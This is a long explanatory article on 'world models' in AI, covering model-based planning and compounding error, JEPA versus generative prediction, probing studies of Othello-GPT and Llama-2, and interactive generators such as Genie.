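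Any agent that searches a model for good outcomes has this problem. Suppose a hundred plans all have a true cost of 10, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will have an estimated cost of about 7.5, and the agent will choose it because of the error. A model can therefore be accurate on average on past data and still mislead a planner. The error bound has to hold for the actions the planner is likely to choose.

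Ha and Schmidhuber's controller chooses each action from the current code and the network's memory, without looking ahead. PlaNet, which Danijar Hafner and others published in 2019, compares possible futures before acting. At every step it draws many random sequences of actions, runs each through the model, and adds up the predicted rewards. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats this a few times. Then, as in LeCun's design, it carries out only the first action of the best sequence before planning again. LeCun prefers a search that uses gradients, but his 2022 paper allows for gradient-free searches like PlaNet's where a small change in an action can cause a sudden jump in cost.

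PlaNet's predicted state has one part that carries memory forward and another that it draws at random to represent uncertainty, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a common structure in this line of work. Hafner's later Dreamer agents kept this structure but stopped planning at every step. They train a policy on imagined rollouts, so choosing an action takes only a single pass through a network. Similarly, in LeCun's 2022 design, a reactive policy learns to imitate plans made with the world model, and the agent can then use the learned skill without running the model.

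### Compounding error

Errors accumulate in a rollout, so a model that predicts single steps accurately can still be unreliable over many steps. If each step independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 50 steps of a rollout are right is 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

| Error per step | Right for 10 steps | Right for 50 steps | Right for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
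| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.2% | 98% | 90% | 82% |

This calculation fits the definition above exactly. If d(s, a) is at most 0.02 everywhere, one can pair the model's random outcomes with the real environment's so that the two sequences match for 50 steps with a probability of at least 36%, which is the best guarantee the bound alone provides.

In many environments, though, classing predictions as right or wrong is too coarse, because an error can persist, shrink or grow over later steps. Suppose a model adds up to 1 mm of error to the robot's predicted position at each step. If earlier errors simply persist, the total can reach 50 mm after 50 steps. If the environment shrinks them by a tenth at each step, as when a robot slides along a wall that keeps it in line, the total stays below 10 mm. If they grow by a tenth at each step, as they might for colliding balls, the total can reach 1.16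 metres. A model's one-step error is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead it can predict accurately, unless one also knows how the environment changes earlier errors.

LeCun uses the same arithmetic against language models. In the 2024 slides, e is the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He concludes that the problem can't be fixed without a major redesign. But the formula also applies to the rollouts of a world model, so it is not by itself a reason to prefer one over the other. The comparison depends on whether each system's errors are independent and whether the system can notice and correct them.

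There are several ways to limit how prediction errors compound. An agent can carry out one action, observe the result and plan again, so that it never acts on the fiftieth step of an old rollout. A model can also be trained on the error of short rollouts as well as that of single steps, as is V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot-control model from LeCun's former group at Meta. In stacked predictors like LeCun's, the upper level can plan in fewer, larger steps. If a plan has only 5 steps, a 2% chance of error at each step leaves about a 90% chance that all of them are right. It is difficult, though, to learn larger steps that are as predictable as the small ones.

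### Predicting observations or representations

Ha and Schmidhuber trained their encoder to reconstruct frames before it had any information about what the agent would need. They noticed that it reproduced the brick pattern on the walls of the fireball game but lost road tiles that mattered in the racing game. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault of one early system or of the whole approach.

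A generative model, in this dispute, learns by predicting observations. It receives the present frame x and an action, predicts the next frame, and compares the result with the frame y that actually followed. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the method LeCun prefers, encodes both frames and makes the comparison between the encodings. LeCun (2025) writes it as follows:

sx = Enc(x), sy = Enc(y)
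py = Pred(sx, a)

Training reduces the distance between the predicted representation py and the actual one sy. The system does not have to turn py back into an image.

LeCun has several arguments against predicting frames. One is that it wastes capacity. In Meta AI's example, a driver needs to anticipate what other cars will do but not the position of each leaf on the trees beside the road, and a model that must reproduce the frame has to use capacity on the leaves too. Another is that it produces blurry predictions. Suppose a pixel will be 1 if a door opens and 0 if it stays shut, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The single prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.5, so the predicted frame is a blend of the open and shut door that matches neither outcome.

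A model could avoid the blur by predicting a probability for every possible outcome, but LeCun considers this intractable for images. A language model can list a probability for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. A frame might consist of 900,000 numbers, each with 256 possible values. The number of possible frames then has over two million digits, which is far too many frames to list.

His colleague Pascale Fung, a co-founder of AMI Labs, compared JEPA with generative models at a machine-learning conference in July 2026. According to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* (2026), she argued that JEPA models are smaller and faster than generative ones such as Cosmos and Genie, and handle noise better, because they aim for causal correctness rather than perfect pixels. AMI Labs is building its business on JEPA, so Fung has a commercial interest in the comparison.

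The argument from blur is now much weaker, because current video generators such as Veo 3 draw one sharp future at random instead of averaging all possible futures. They can do this without writing out the full distribution. In April 2026 LeCun still said that generative prediction "does not work" for video, which is too strong if it means that such models can't produce a convincing next frame. The argument from waste is harder to dismiss, because a sharp picture of leaves doesn't help a driver any more than a blurred one does.

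### Collapse and its prevention

JEPA has a problem that frame prediction lacks. Suppose the encoder ignores its input and returns the same list of numbers, c, for every frame, and the predictor also always returns c. The training error is then

‖py − sy‖² = ‖c − c‖² = 0

which is the best possible score. The model has learned nothing, since an open door and a shut door have the same representation. Researchers call this collapse. A model that predicts pixels can't cheat in this way because the data fix its target. For the door pixel above, always answering 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.25, so there is something to gain from finding out when the door opens. In a JEPA, the system produces the target as well as the prediction, and can make them agree by emptying both. It can also cheat by degrees. Shrinking every representation to a tenth of its size cuts the squared error to a hundredth.

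The latent variable z gives the model a second way to reduce its prediction error without learning what actions do. If z can carry any amount of information about the next frame, it can contain the answer, and the predictor doesn't need to use the action. LeCun's 2024 recipe therefore maximises the information in the representations of x and y separately, while minimising the prediction error and the information in z.

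There are several ways to put the first two into practice:

- VICReg, a method from LeCun's group, penalises the encoder if any component of the representation varies too little from one frame to another, which rules out the constant c. It also penalises components that duplicate each other, since otherwise they could all vary while encoding a single fact.
- SIGReg pushes the whole collection of representations towards a round, bell-shaped cloud and checks the shape along many directions. LeWorldModel, a small JEPA world model from 2026, uses it and needs only this penalty and the prediction error.
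- Distillation methods use a second encoder, a slowly updated copy of the first, to produce the targets. Training does not adjust this copy to make the prediction come true. LeCun conceded in 2024 that nobody completely understood why this works.
- V-JEPA 2-AC learns what a robot's actions do on top of an encoder that is already trained and no longer changes, so its targets stay put.

Contrastive methods, which push the representations of unrelated frames apart, also prevent collapse, but LeCun advises against them because they scale badly as representations get larger.

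None of these methods ensures that the representation holds the right information. If each flat the robot visits has wallpaper of a different colour, an encoder that records only the wallpaper would pass the test for variety and still predict perfectly, because the colour never changes within a flat. The encoder can also lower its prediction error by leaving out both the leaves beside the road and the lock on the bedroom door, since both are hard to predict. Only the lock matters to the robot, but the objective doesn't distinguish between them. A limited z can help by letting the model represent a few unpredictable facts, and a large representation can help by leaving room for more than the wallpaper, but experiments are needed to show whether this is enough.

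### The generative reply

*Critiques of World Models* (Xing et al., 2025) defines a world model as a generative model that simulates possibilities in the physical, social and mental worlds. It writes this as s' ~ p(s' | s, a), meaning that the next state s' is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the current state s and the action a. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* summarises the goal of such a model as simulating the possibilities an agent can act on, rather than copying the world exhaustively or producing futures that merely look plausible.

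This definition already answers part of LeCun's case, because the model generates a state, which can be as abstract as one likes. Xing and his colleagues would train such a model by having it predict an abstract state and then decode that state into an observation, so that the prediction can be checked against real data. Training with the decoder penalizes collapse in the encoder. An agent can still plan without the decoder.

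PlaNet and the early Dreamer agents predict future states in latent space, as LeCun recommends, but they learn what those states should contain partly by reconstructing frames. The two sides largely agree that an agent should imagine the future in latent space, but disagree about whether a decoder or a penalty against collapse should keep the imagined states tied to the real world.

The Shanghai team takes a middle position. It agrees that exact pixels should not be the final aim, but argues that reconstruction is a good way to find out what a representation has lost. If the decoder can't draw the door in the right place, the door's position is probably not in the code. The team adds that only testing can settle how much reconstruction matters. The team's view seems right, and it suggests that decoders could be useful even in a JEPA, for inspecting the finished model. The wallpaper problem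 affects both approaches. A model trained with a decoder will record the wallpaper because it fills much of the frame, and may miss a keyhole because it is small.

### MuZero, a model of what matters for one task

MuZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2019, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi and did very well at Atari video games, all without access to the rules. It plans with a learned model, but the model predicts neither frames nor representations of frames. It has three parts:

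s⁰ = h(recent observations)
rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

MuZero's first function turns what the program has observed into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the immediate reward, r, and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and predicts which moves are promising, p, and the eventual outcome, v. MuZero chooses a move by using these functions to search a tree of possible continuations. Training compares r with the rewards the program received, v with the actual outcome, and p with the moves the search favoured. It never compares the hidden state with the board. Collapse is less of a danger here because the rewards come from outside the system.

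MuZero has the form that the dynamics sense requires, since g takes a state and an action and returns the next state. But the error bound is hard to apply, because d(s, a) compares probabilities of the same next states, and MuZero's hidden states are not mapped to board positions. One can measure its errors about rewards, values and moves, but those may be small even if the hidden state leaves out a great deal. Calio's post calls such models "value-equivalent" and notes that they can be strong for planning but hard to interpret as simulators.

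A model can predict everything that matters for one task and still lack information needed for another. Suppose the bedroom door in the flat no longer sticks. The hall and the study now both lead to the kitchen and the bedroom, so both are one move from the charger in the bedroom. A model that treated them as a single state would predict every reward, value and best move correctly. If the owner then moves the charger to the study, a robot in the study is at the charger and a robot in the hall is two moves away, but the model still represents both positions as the same state. It therefore fails at the new task, although the layout of the flat has not changed.

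*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) proposes a criterion that this merged model fails. Under this criterion, a good latent model should recover all the information about the state from the observations, whatever the task, so that it can serve every task defined in terms of that state. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, is less strict. Zhu accepts that no model reproduces everything and that different models may represent different parts of an environment, but takes the word "world" to express an ambition to learn what is useful across many environments and tasks, not just for a single application.

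The two views converge as the range of tasks grows, because a model that can leave out a lot for one task has to be complete to cover every possible task. If the reward is 1 for arriving in a particular room and 0 otherwise, the expected reward for an action equals the probability that the action leads to that room. A model that predicted this reward correctly for each of the four rooms would contain the whole transition function, even if it was built only to predict rewards.

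MuZero is somewhere in between, depending on the game. In Go, a single stone can decide who wins, so a program that judges positions well has to keep track of most of the board. In a video game, it can ignore the scenery. MuZero learned each game separately, and its model of Go doesn't help it play chess. It seems to have a world model in the dynamics sense, but only of the aspects of a game that matter for winning. This limit matters for the argument about general intelligence because a general agent doesn't know in advance which tasks it will face, so it can't know which details it can safely ignore.

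LeCun's design has the same tension. His 2022 paper says that which aspects of the world are relevant depends on the task, and that predictions should be made in a representation that contains the information relevant to that task. In his 2025 slides, he calls for a system that discovers structure independently of the task. The two are compatible if the system first learns broadly and then selects what each task needs. In his architecture, the configurator does the selecting, but he left that module largely unspecified.

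## A world model as an internal representation of the present state

In this sense, a world model is an internal encoding of the environment's current state, whether or not it predicts anything. This is usually what people mean when they say a chatbot has a world model. Developers don't build a separate component into a chatbot to predict the effects of actions, so researchers have to look for any world model it has in its internal activity.

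Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give the most exact definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* The three Harvard researchers wanted to replace vague phrases such as "common sense" with conditions that an experiment can check.

### The definition

A neural network turns an input into an output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cut the network in two at some layer and add the world that produced the input:

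W —α→ X —f₁→ Z —f₂→ Y

W is the world, X is the input, and the observation function α covers everything that turns the world into the input. The first half of the network, f₁, turns the input into internal activity, Z, and the second half, f₂, turns that activity into the output, Y. For the robot in the four-room flat, W is the flat and everything in it, α is the camera, X is a frame, Z is the activity of one layer, and Y is a command to the motors.

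A world model, M, is a simplified description of the world, such as "bedroom door open" or "bedroom door shut". There are two ways to arrive at it. A person can look at the door and describe it, which amounts to a function φ from W to M. A researcher can instead apply a read-out function, g, to the network's activity. Z contains the world model M if both give the same answer in every state w of the world:

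g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

In practice they only have to agree approximately, because networks are rarely perfect.

Without further limits, this condition would be far too easy to meet. Suppose the first half of the robot's network passes the camera image on unchanged. A researcher could then use a powerful image-recognition program as g. Its output would be correct, but the program would have worked out the state of the door from the image, rather than the robot's network. If the researcher could also choose φ, they could call the output of any g a model by defining φ as whatever makes the equation true.

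Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance. The usual choice for g is a linear function, which multiplies each internal number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A single neuron or a very small network would also work. For φ, they suggest functions that a person can understand, and admit that this class is somewhat vague. Researchers call a read-out trained on examples a probe, and much of the definition formalises how they already use probes.

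The definition does not cover the effects of actions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg leave those for future work and liken their kind of model to a map, a term they borrow from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. They also point out that a trained predictor like Ha and Schmidhuber's does not necessarily contain a world model in their sense.

### The sentiment neuron

Their main example is a network that Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found one neuron whose activity indicated, as accurately as the best purpose-built systems of the time, whether a review was positive or negative.

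| Symbol | In the sentiment example |
|---|---|
| W | The world in which people wrote the reviews, including their feelings |
| α | Writing and collecting the reviews |
| X | The text of a review so far |
| Z | The activity of the network's neurons |
| Y | The next character |
| M | The writer's sentiment |
| φ | A human labeller's judgement of the sentiment |
| g | Picking out one neuron |

The read-out is very simple because it uses only one neuron. The three researchers also tested whether the neuron affected the output by fixing its value while the network generated text. The text was negative when the value was zero and positive when it was one. The neuron influences the tone of the text, though it does not determine which character comes next. A later study questioned its role in prediction, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg consider that study's results unclear.

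### Ruling out trivial cases

A network can satisfy the definition trivially, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add several conditions. The most important is that a world model counts as learned only if no function as simple as g can compute it directly from the raw input X. For example, if g is linear, no linear function of X can give the same output.

Inputs often contain more information than is obvious. Suppose a network receives a ball's position every tenth of a second, and the last two positions are 10 cm and 12 cm. The ball's speed is their difference divided by the time between them, or 20 cm per second. This is a linear function of the input, so we would learn little about the network by finding the speed in its activity. The mathematician Floris Takens proved more generally that a long enough series of measurements of one quantity usually determines the full state of a system. Even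 simple counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear model of facts such as which capital belongs to which country.

This condition helps decide whether the robot that follows the best policy by counting failed pushes has a learned world model of the lock. If its input is a list that marks each failed push with a 1, the count is the sum of the list, which is a linear function. The counter is then not a learned world model, although a high count makes a lock likely. If the input is video, recognising a failed push takes more than a weighted sum of pixels, so the same counter could qualify as a rough model.

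They call a world model emergent if no simple function could compute it from the output either. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative must represent sentiment somewhere, because that is its task. The sentiment neuron is more interesting because its network was trained only to predict characters.

A world model is causal if the second half of the network uses it. A layer might encode the state of the bedroom door in some neurons while the rest of the network takes its input only from other neurons. The probe would succeed, but the encoding would not affect what the robot does. Researchers test for this by changing the encoding and checking whether the output changes to match, as with the sentiment neuron.

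Finally, a world model can be local, meaning it works only for some inputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

### Why perfect performance is not enough

A program for noughts and crosses could store the resulting board for each of the roughly 550,000 possible sequences of moves. It would make no errors because it would look up every answer in a table, so in the dynamics sense it would have a perfect world model of the game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model at all. In their view, most arguments about world models are really about how a system works, since that affects whether it will perform well in untested cases.

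Their formal conditions also exclude the table, but for a less satisfying reason. In noughts and crosses, marks never move or change, so a weighted sum over the list of moves is enough to work out what is on each square. Under these conditions, even a program that kept a proper board would not count as having a learned world model of it. A fair test needs a game in which the board is harder to work out from the moves.

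### Othello-GPT

Othello is such a game. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on an 8 by 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can affect squares far away.

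In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves such as "E3, D3, C4". The model had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The training data included neither the rules nor a picture of the board, so it did not specify that C4 is next to B4. One training set contained 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random, and the other came from about 140,000 championship games.

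On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training, 5.17% after training on the championship games, and 0.01% after training on the random games. To check whether the network had memorised games, the team trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

The team then trained 64 probes, one per square, to tell from the network's activity whether its square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, each a small neural network, were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

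Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) that this did not convince her, because the network's activity might have been just a compressed copy of the moves, from which a nonlinear probe had learned to work out the board. The comparison with the untrained network partly answers her objection, because an untrained network also preserves information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe did badly on it. But training could have put the moves into a form that made the board easier to compute from them.

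The team's stronger evidence came from changing the network's activity. They picked a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the network's internal numbers in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to black. They repeated the change in every later layer, because the network otherwise partly restored the original colour. Then they compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal move as an error. The new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 for the network's original predictions. On boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59, a result that memorised games could not explain.

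Kenneth Li's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023) compares the network to a crow that sits outside a window and hears two people call out their Othello moves. The crow starts calling legal moves too, and one of the players finds birdseed on the windowsill arranged like the board. When someone rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, so it must be using the seeds to choose its moves.

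### A simpler way to read the board

The linear probes failed because of the labels they were trained on. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes were right about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 75% for linear probes trained on black and white. If errors on different squares were independent, the probes would get the whole board right in only about 73% of positions.

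Algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ. To identify its colour, a linear probe would have to make am + bt + c positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The values for the two black cases add up to 2c, so c must be positive. But the values for the two white cases also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No linear probe can therefore recover the colour from m and t, although together they determine it.

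The new probes also made interventions much simpler. Nanda and his colleagues changed the owner of a disc by adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's activity, instead of adjusting it step by step. The average error was 0.10, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. When they erased a disc, the average error was 0.02. Mitchell says this work made her rethink her position, and that she and some collaborators tried to disprove its findings but failed.

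*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) comes close to testing the "learned" condition. Garg measured how accurately each square can be predicted from a record of who placed a disc where, without working out any colour flips. This is the baseline a probe has to beat. When squares were labelled black or white, the baseline was 80% and Garg's linear probe scored only 74%, so it gave no evidence of anything beyond the record of placements. When they were labelled "mine" or "yours", the baseline was 81% and the linear probe reached 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The network must therefore have computed the effect of the flips, or something that closely tracks it.

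In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard used new probing methods to extend the question from this one small network to seven language models. They compared models with and without earlier training on ordinary language, using both championship and computer-generated games.

### Many local rules

A network could represent the board accurately and still compute it in a haphazard way. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) examined how Othello-GPT works out the board and found many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. Mitchell describes one neuron whose activity matches this rule: if a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". The rule does not depend on who owned the discs in that row, so it will sometimes be wrong. Other rules contradict one another,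 but the rules together nearly always give the right board.

Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well using circles that moved on other circles. She expects a proper world model to be more like an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system that makes many questions easy to answer. In her view, a world model should be abstract and easy to use as well as causal, and the work on Othello-GPT has shown only that the model's encoding is causal and relevant to its task. A set of rules about particular squares could not easily be adapted to a 10 by 10 board, for example. She concludes that there is not yet strong evidence that large language models have abstract world models, and that large collections of heuristics may explain much of what the language models can do.

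One reply is that the rules Lin and her colleagues found are mostly ways of computing the board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model by what a network's activity represents, however the network arrives at it. If a collection of crude rules produces an accurate board, and the network uses that board to choose moves, the network has a world model in the state-representation sense. Mitchell's objection amounts to saying that this sense is too weak. That may be true, but the objection does not undermine the experiments.

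A commenter on the post by Lin and her colleagues suggested that such rules may be close to the best solution for a network of this design. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so the network can't update the board one move at a time. It has to work out the board from all the moves in a few steps, and many rules applied in parallel suit that constraint. Lin and her colleagues could not rule out that the network has also learned a compact algorithm.

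The network also seems to combine its representation of the board with shortcuts for choosing moves. Nanda and his colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, it often settles on the correct legal moves before the layer where the full board becomes readable. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. But when the researchers edited the network's representation of the board in these late positions, its predictions still changed to match, with an average error of 0.11 against 1.99 without the edit. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect many networks to combine a world model with shortcuts, and say that the world model may explain only part of what a network does.

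Later work has begun to identify the parts involved. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes individual neurons by rules about what is on the board, and finds that the neurons whose rules concern trapping discs are concentrated in the fifth and sixth layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess program Leela also represents good future moves, and depends on these representations in some positions. Leela receives the board as input and learned to play well, so this result is little evidence about networks that learn only from lists of moves.

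### Evidence from large language models

Othello-GPT is a small model, and its whole world is a board of 64 squares. For large language models, researchers can rarely write down the state of the world that the model is supposed to represent, so they probe for particular facts. Garg re-examined several well-known studies of this kind, all on Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. For each study, he calculated how well one could predict the same facts from the wording or spelling of the input alone.

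| What the probe predicts | From the text alone | From the model's activity |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places around the world | 0.61 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Coordinates of places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.80 to 0.86 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Whether a translation is correct, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| A user's age group, from a conversation | 0.98 | 0.98 |

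The scores for places are the share of the variation the probe accounts for, and the other scores are the share of correct answers. Scores given as a range cover a smaller and a larger model.

The spelling of a place's name reveals a surprising amount about its location, but the models' activity contains much more information about the locations of places around the world and in the United States. For places in New York City, the activity adds little or nothing to clues such as borough names and street numbers. The most striking result is that a truth probe trained on statements such as "fifty is larger than thirty" could also distinguish correct translations from incorrect ones, even though the wording of the number statements is no help with translations.

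The result for age does not support the claim that the models represent their users. GPT-3.5 and the model under study, Llama-2-Chat, had written the conversations by playing users of a given age, and the wording revealed that age. A simple word count therefore predicted age as well as the probe did. Garg notes that such data can neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

Even the good results for places may not meet the "learned" condition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who discuss the same study, point out that statistics about which words appear together already contain rough geographical information. Garg's comparison rules out spelling as an explanation, but the model could still be storing such statistics with little further processing. These studies support the claim that large language models represent some facts about the world in a form that is easy to read. They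 don't show that the models combine these facts into a single, up-to-date description of a situation, as Othello-GPT does with its 64 squares.

### What probes cannot show

A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it in that form. In Othello-GPT, a nonlinear probe could read whether a disc was black or white, and a linear probe could read whether it was "mine" or "yours". Interventions based on either probe succeeded, with average errors of 0.12 for the nonlinear probe and 0.10 for the linear one. The network probably uses the simpler, linear encoding, but the interventions alone can't show this, because changing one encoding also changes the other.

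Researchers can also miss an encoding by looking for the wrong quantity. Nanda and his colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron for the square of the distance between two objects. The formula for gravity uses the squared distance, so that is the natural quantity for the network to encode, but someone probing for distance would call the representation nonlinear.

Failed interventions are hard to interpret too. If a researcher edits an encoding in one layer and the output stays the same, the network may not use it, or later layers may have restored the original information from elsewhere. Nanda and his colleagues had to edit several layers before the predictions changed reliably.

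An accurate read-out of the present state also does not show that a network models how states change. Othello-GPT does contain some information about changes, since Nanda and his colleagues could read from its activity which discs had just changed colour, and removing this information altered the predicted moves. A researcher could also predict the result of a possible move by adding it to the list of moves and using a probe to read the resulting board from the network's activity. The network and probe together would then meet the requirements of the dynamics sense of "world model", but this would not show that the network itself works out a move's result before predicting that move.

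Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, argue that reading board states from a network's activity reveals little about how it captures the rules of a game. Using linear probes on Othello-GPT, they found that its activity distinguishes legal from illegal moves, and also different ways of breaking the rules, such as playing on an occupied square. They then tried to detect illegal moves without training a probe on labelled examples, by measuring how much the network's activity changed from one move to the next. Given one legal and one illegal move, this method identified the illegal one about 68% of the time, and a refined version about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are correlational, and the paper did not test whether the network uses this information. Even if it does, it could represent which moves are legal without representing how each would change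 the board.

A more direct test is to edit the state once and see whether the change carries through to later predictions. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on three systems that predict the next frames of simple games and control tasks. In one platform game, the unedited system predicted the terrain with 72% accuracy. Replacing its internal activity with the activity computed from the real scene raised this to 96%. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70%, compared with 61% in a run without the edit. The benefit had shrunk from 24 percentage points to 9, even though the system was built to predict what follows from each state.

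## A world model as a generated environment

In the generated-environment sense, a world model is a system that produces an environment, usually as video or 3D scenes, that a person or agent can watch or act in. Google DeepMind and World Labs call products of this kind world models.

A robot's predictions about its flat can be checked against the real flat, but a generated flat has no real counterpart. It therefore has no true transition function, and the error d(s, a) from the dynamics sense is undefined until someone chooses a standard of comparison. The standard could be consistency, such as whether the kitchen looks the same when the user returns to it, or realism, such as whether a dropped cup falls as it would in a real flat. A system can do well on one and badly on the other.

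### Three kinds of generator

A text-to-video generator, such as OpenAI's Sora or Google's Veo, turns a description into a finished clip. Given the prompt "a robot pushes a bedroom door", it produces a few seconds of video, and the viewer can't influence what happens in it. Most of these systems start from random noise and refine all the frames together, so the end of the clip can shape the beginning. In effect, the system draws a whole sequence of frames x at once:

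p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T | prompt)

An interactive generator, such as Google DeepMind's Genie, produces one frame at a time and takes the user's actions into account:

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ, prompt)

An interactive world model can't refine the whole sequence together, because the user has not yet chosen the next action. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes generating frame by frame as generally harder than generating an entire video, because inaccuracies accumulate as frames build on earlier ones.

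The third kind generates a persistent 3D scene, as World Labs' Marble does. Its output describes the geometry of a place, which ordinary graphics software can draw from any position. One common format, the Gaussian splat, stores a scene as a very large number of small coloured blobs, each with a position, shape and transparency. A chair behind the user stays where it is because its blobs are still in the file. But the file describes only how the scene looks. The bedroom door won't move when someone pushes it unless a developer loads the scene into a game engine and programs the door to swing.

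| | Text-to-video | Interactive | Persistent 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Sora, Veo | Genie | Marble |
| What the user controls | The prompt | The prompt and each action | The prompt or layout, then the viewpoint |
| What keeps unseen objects in place | The network, for a short clip | The network's use of earlier frames | The stored geometry |
| Does it predict what actions do? | No | Yes | Only how the view changes |

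### How an interactive generator works

Suppose a user describes the four-room flat to Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in August 2025. The system draws the hall. When the user presses the forward key, a network takes the description, the frames so far and the key press, and draws the next frame. It then adds that frame to the history and repeats the process, 24 times a second. This leaves about 42 milliseconds to produce each frame, which at Genie 3's resolution of 720p consists of some 2.8 million numbers. A language model writes in much the same way, except that it produces tokens instead of frames and takes no user input between them.

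A conventional video game relies on an engine, in which programmers have written rules for collisions, light and gravity, but Genie has no engine. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, one of its researchers gives the example of a ball that starts rolling when the user bumps into it, although no program calculates the collision.

To learn what actions do, such a network needs examples of actions, but videos on the internet don't include a record of the keys pressed. The first Genie, which DeepMind described in 2024, inferred the actions instead. During training, one network took successive frames and summarised the change between them as one of eight codes. Another network predicted the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. One of eight codes carries only three bits of information, far too little to describe a frame, so the codes came to represent changes that recur in many videos, such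 as a character moving left or jumping. LeCun's recipe limits the information in the latent variable z for the same reason. After training, the player chose the codes directly.

A generator trained on videos of people has the same problem as the robot that watched its housemate avoid locked doors. If the people in the videos also avoid locked doors, the generator could learn that doors nearly always open when pushed, and show nearly every door opening to a user who pushes all the doors in a building.

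### Memory and how long it lasts

Oasis, an early interactive generator released in the autumn of 2024, imitated the game Minecraft by generating each frame from the previous one. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noticed that whenever he looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, the system replaced the world around him with a new one. A frame full of blue sky contains no information about the house behind the player, so a network that relies on recent frames has to generate new surroundings.

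The remedy is to let the network use older frames. According to Parker-Holder and Fruchter, when a user of Genie 3 returns to a place after a minute, the network has to find the relevant information from a minute ago to show the place correctly, and it has to do this several times a second as the history grows. They call the consistency "emergent", meaning that nobody built in a map of the scene. In one of their examples, the trees beside a building stay the same as they go in and out of view.

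Google's figures for how long a generated world stays consistent have risen quickly. Genie 2, from December 2024, could remember a scene for around 10 seconds, according to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025). Parker-Holder and Fruchter said that Genie 3 had a visual memory of up to one minute and that its environments stayed largely consistent for several minutes. Google gave lower figures at a later conference for game developers. TechSpot reports that the company said the initial release had kept a world consistent for only a few seconds, and the improved version for about a minute.

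Google announced Genie 4, the current version, on October 27, 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*), and opened it to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan three weeks later (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). It keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026), and also generates sound and speech. Google describes it as an early, experimental model whose longer sessions can still contain visual inconsistencies.

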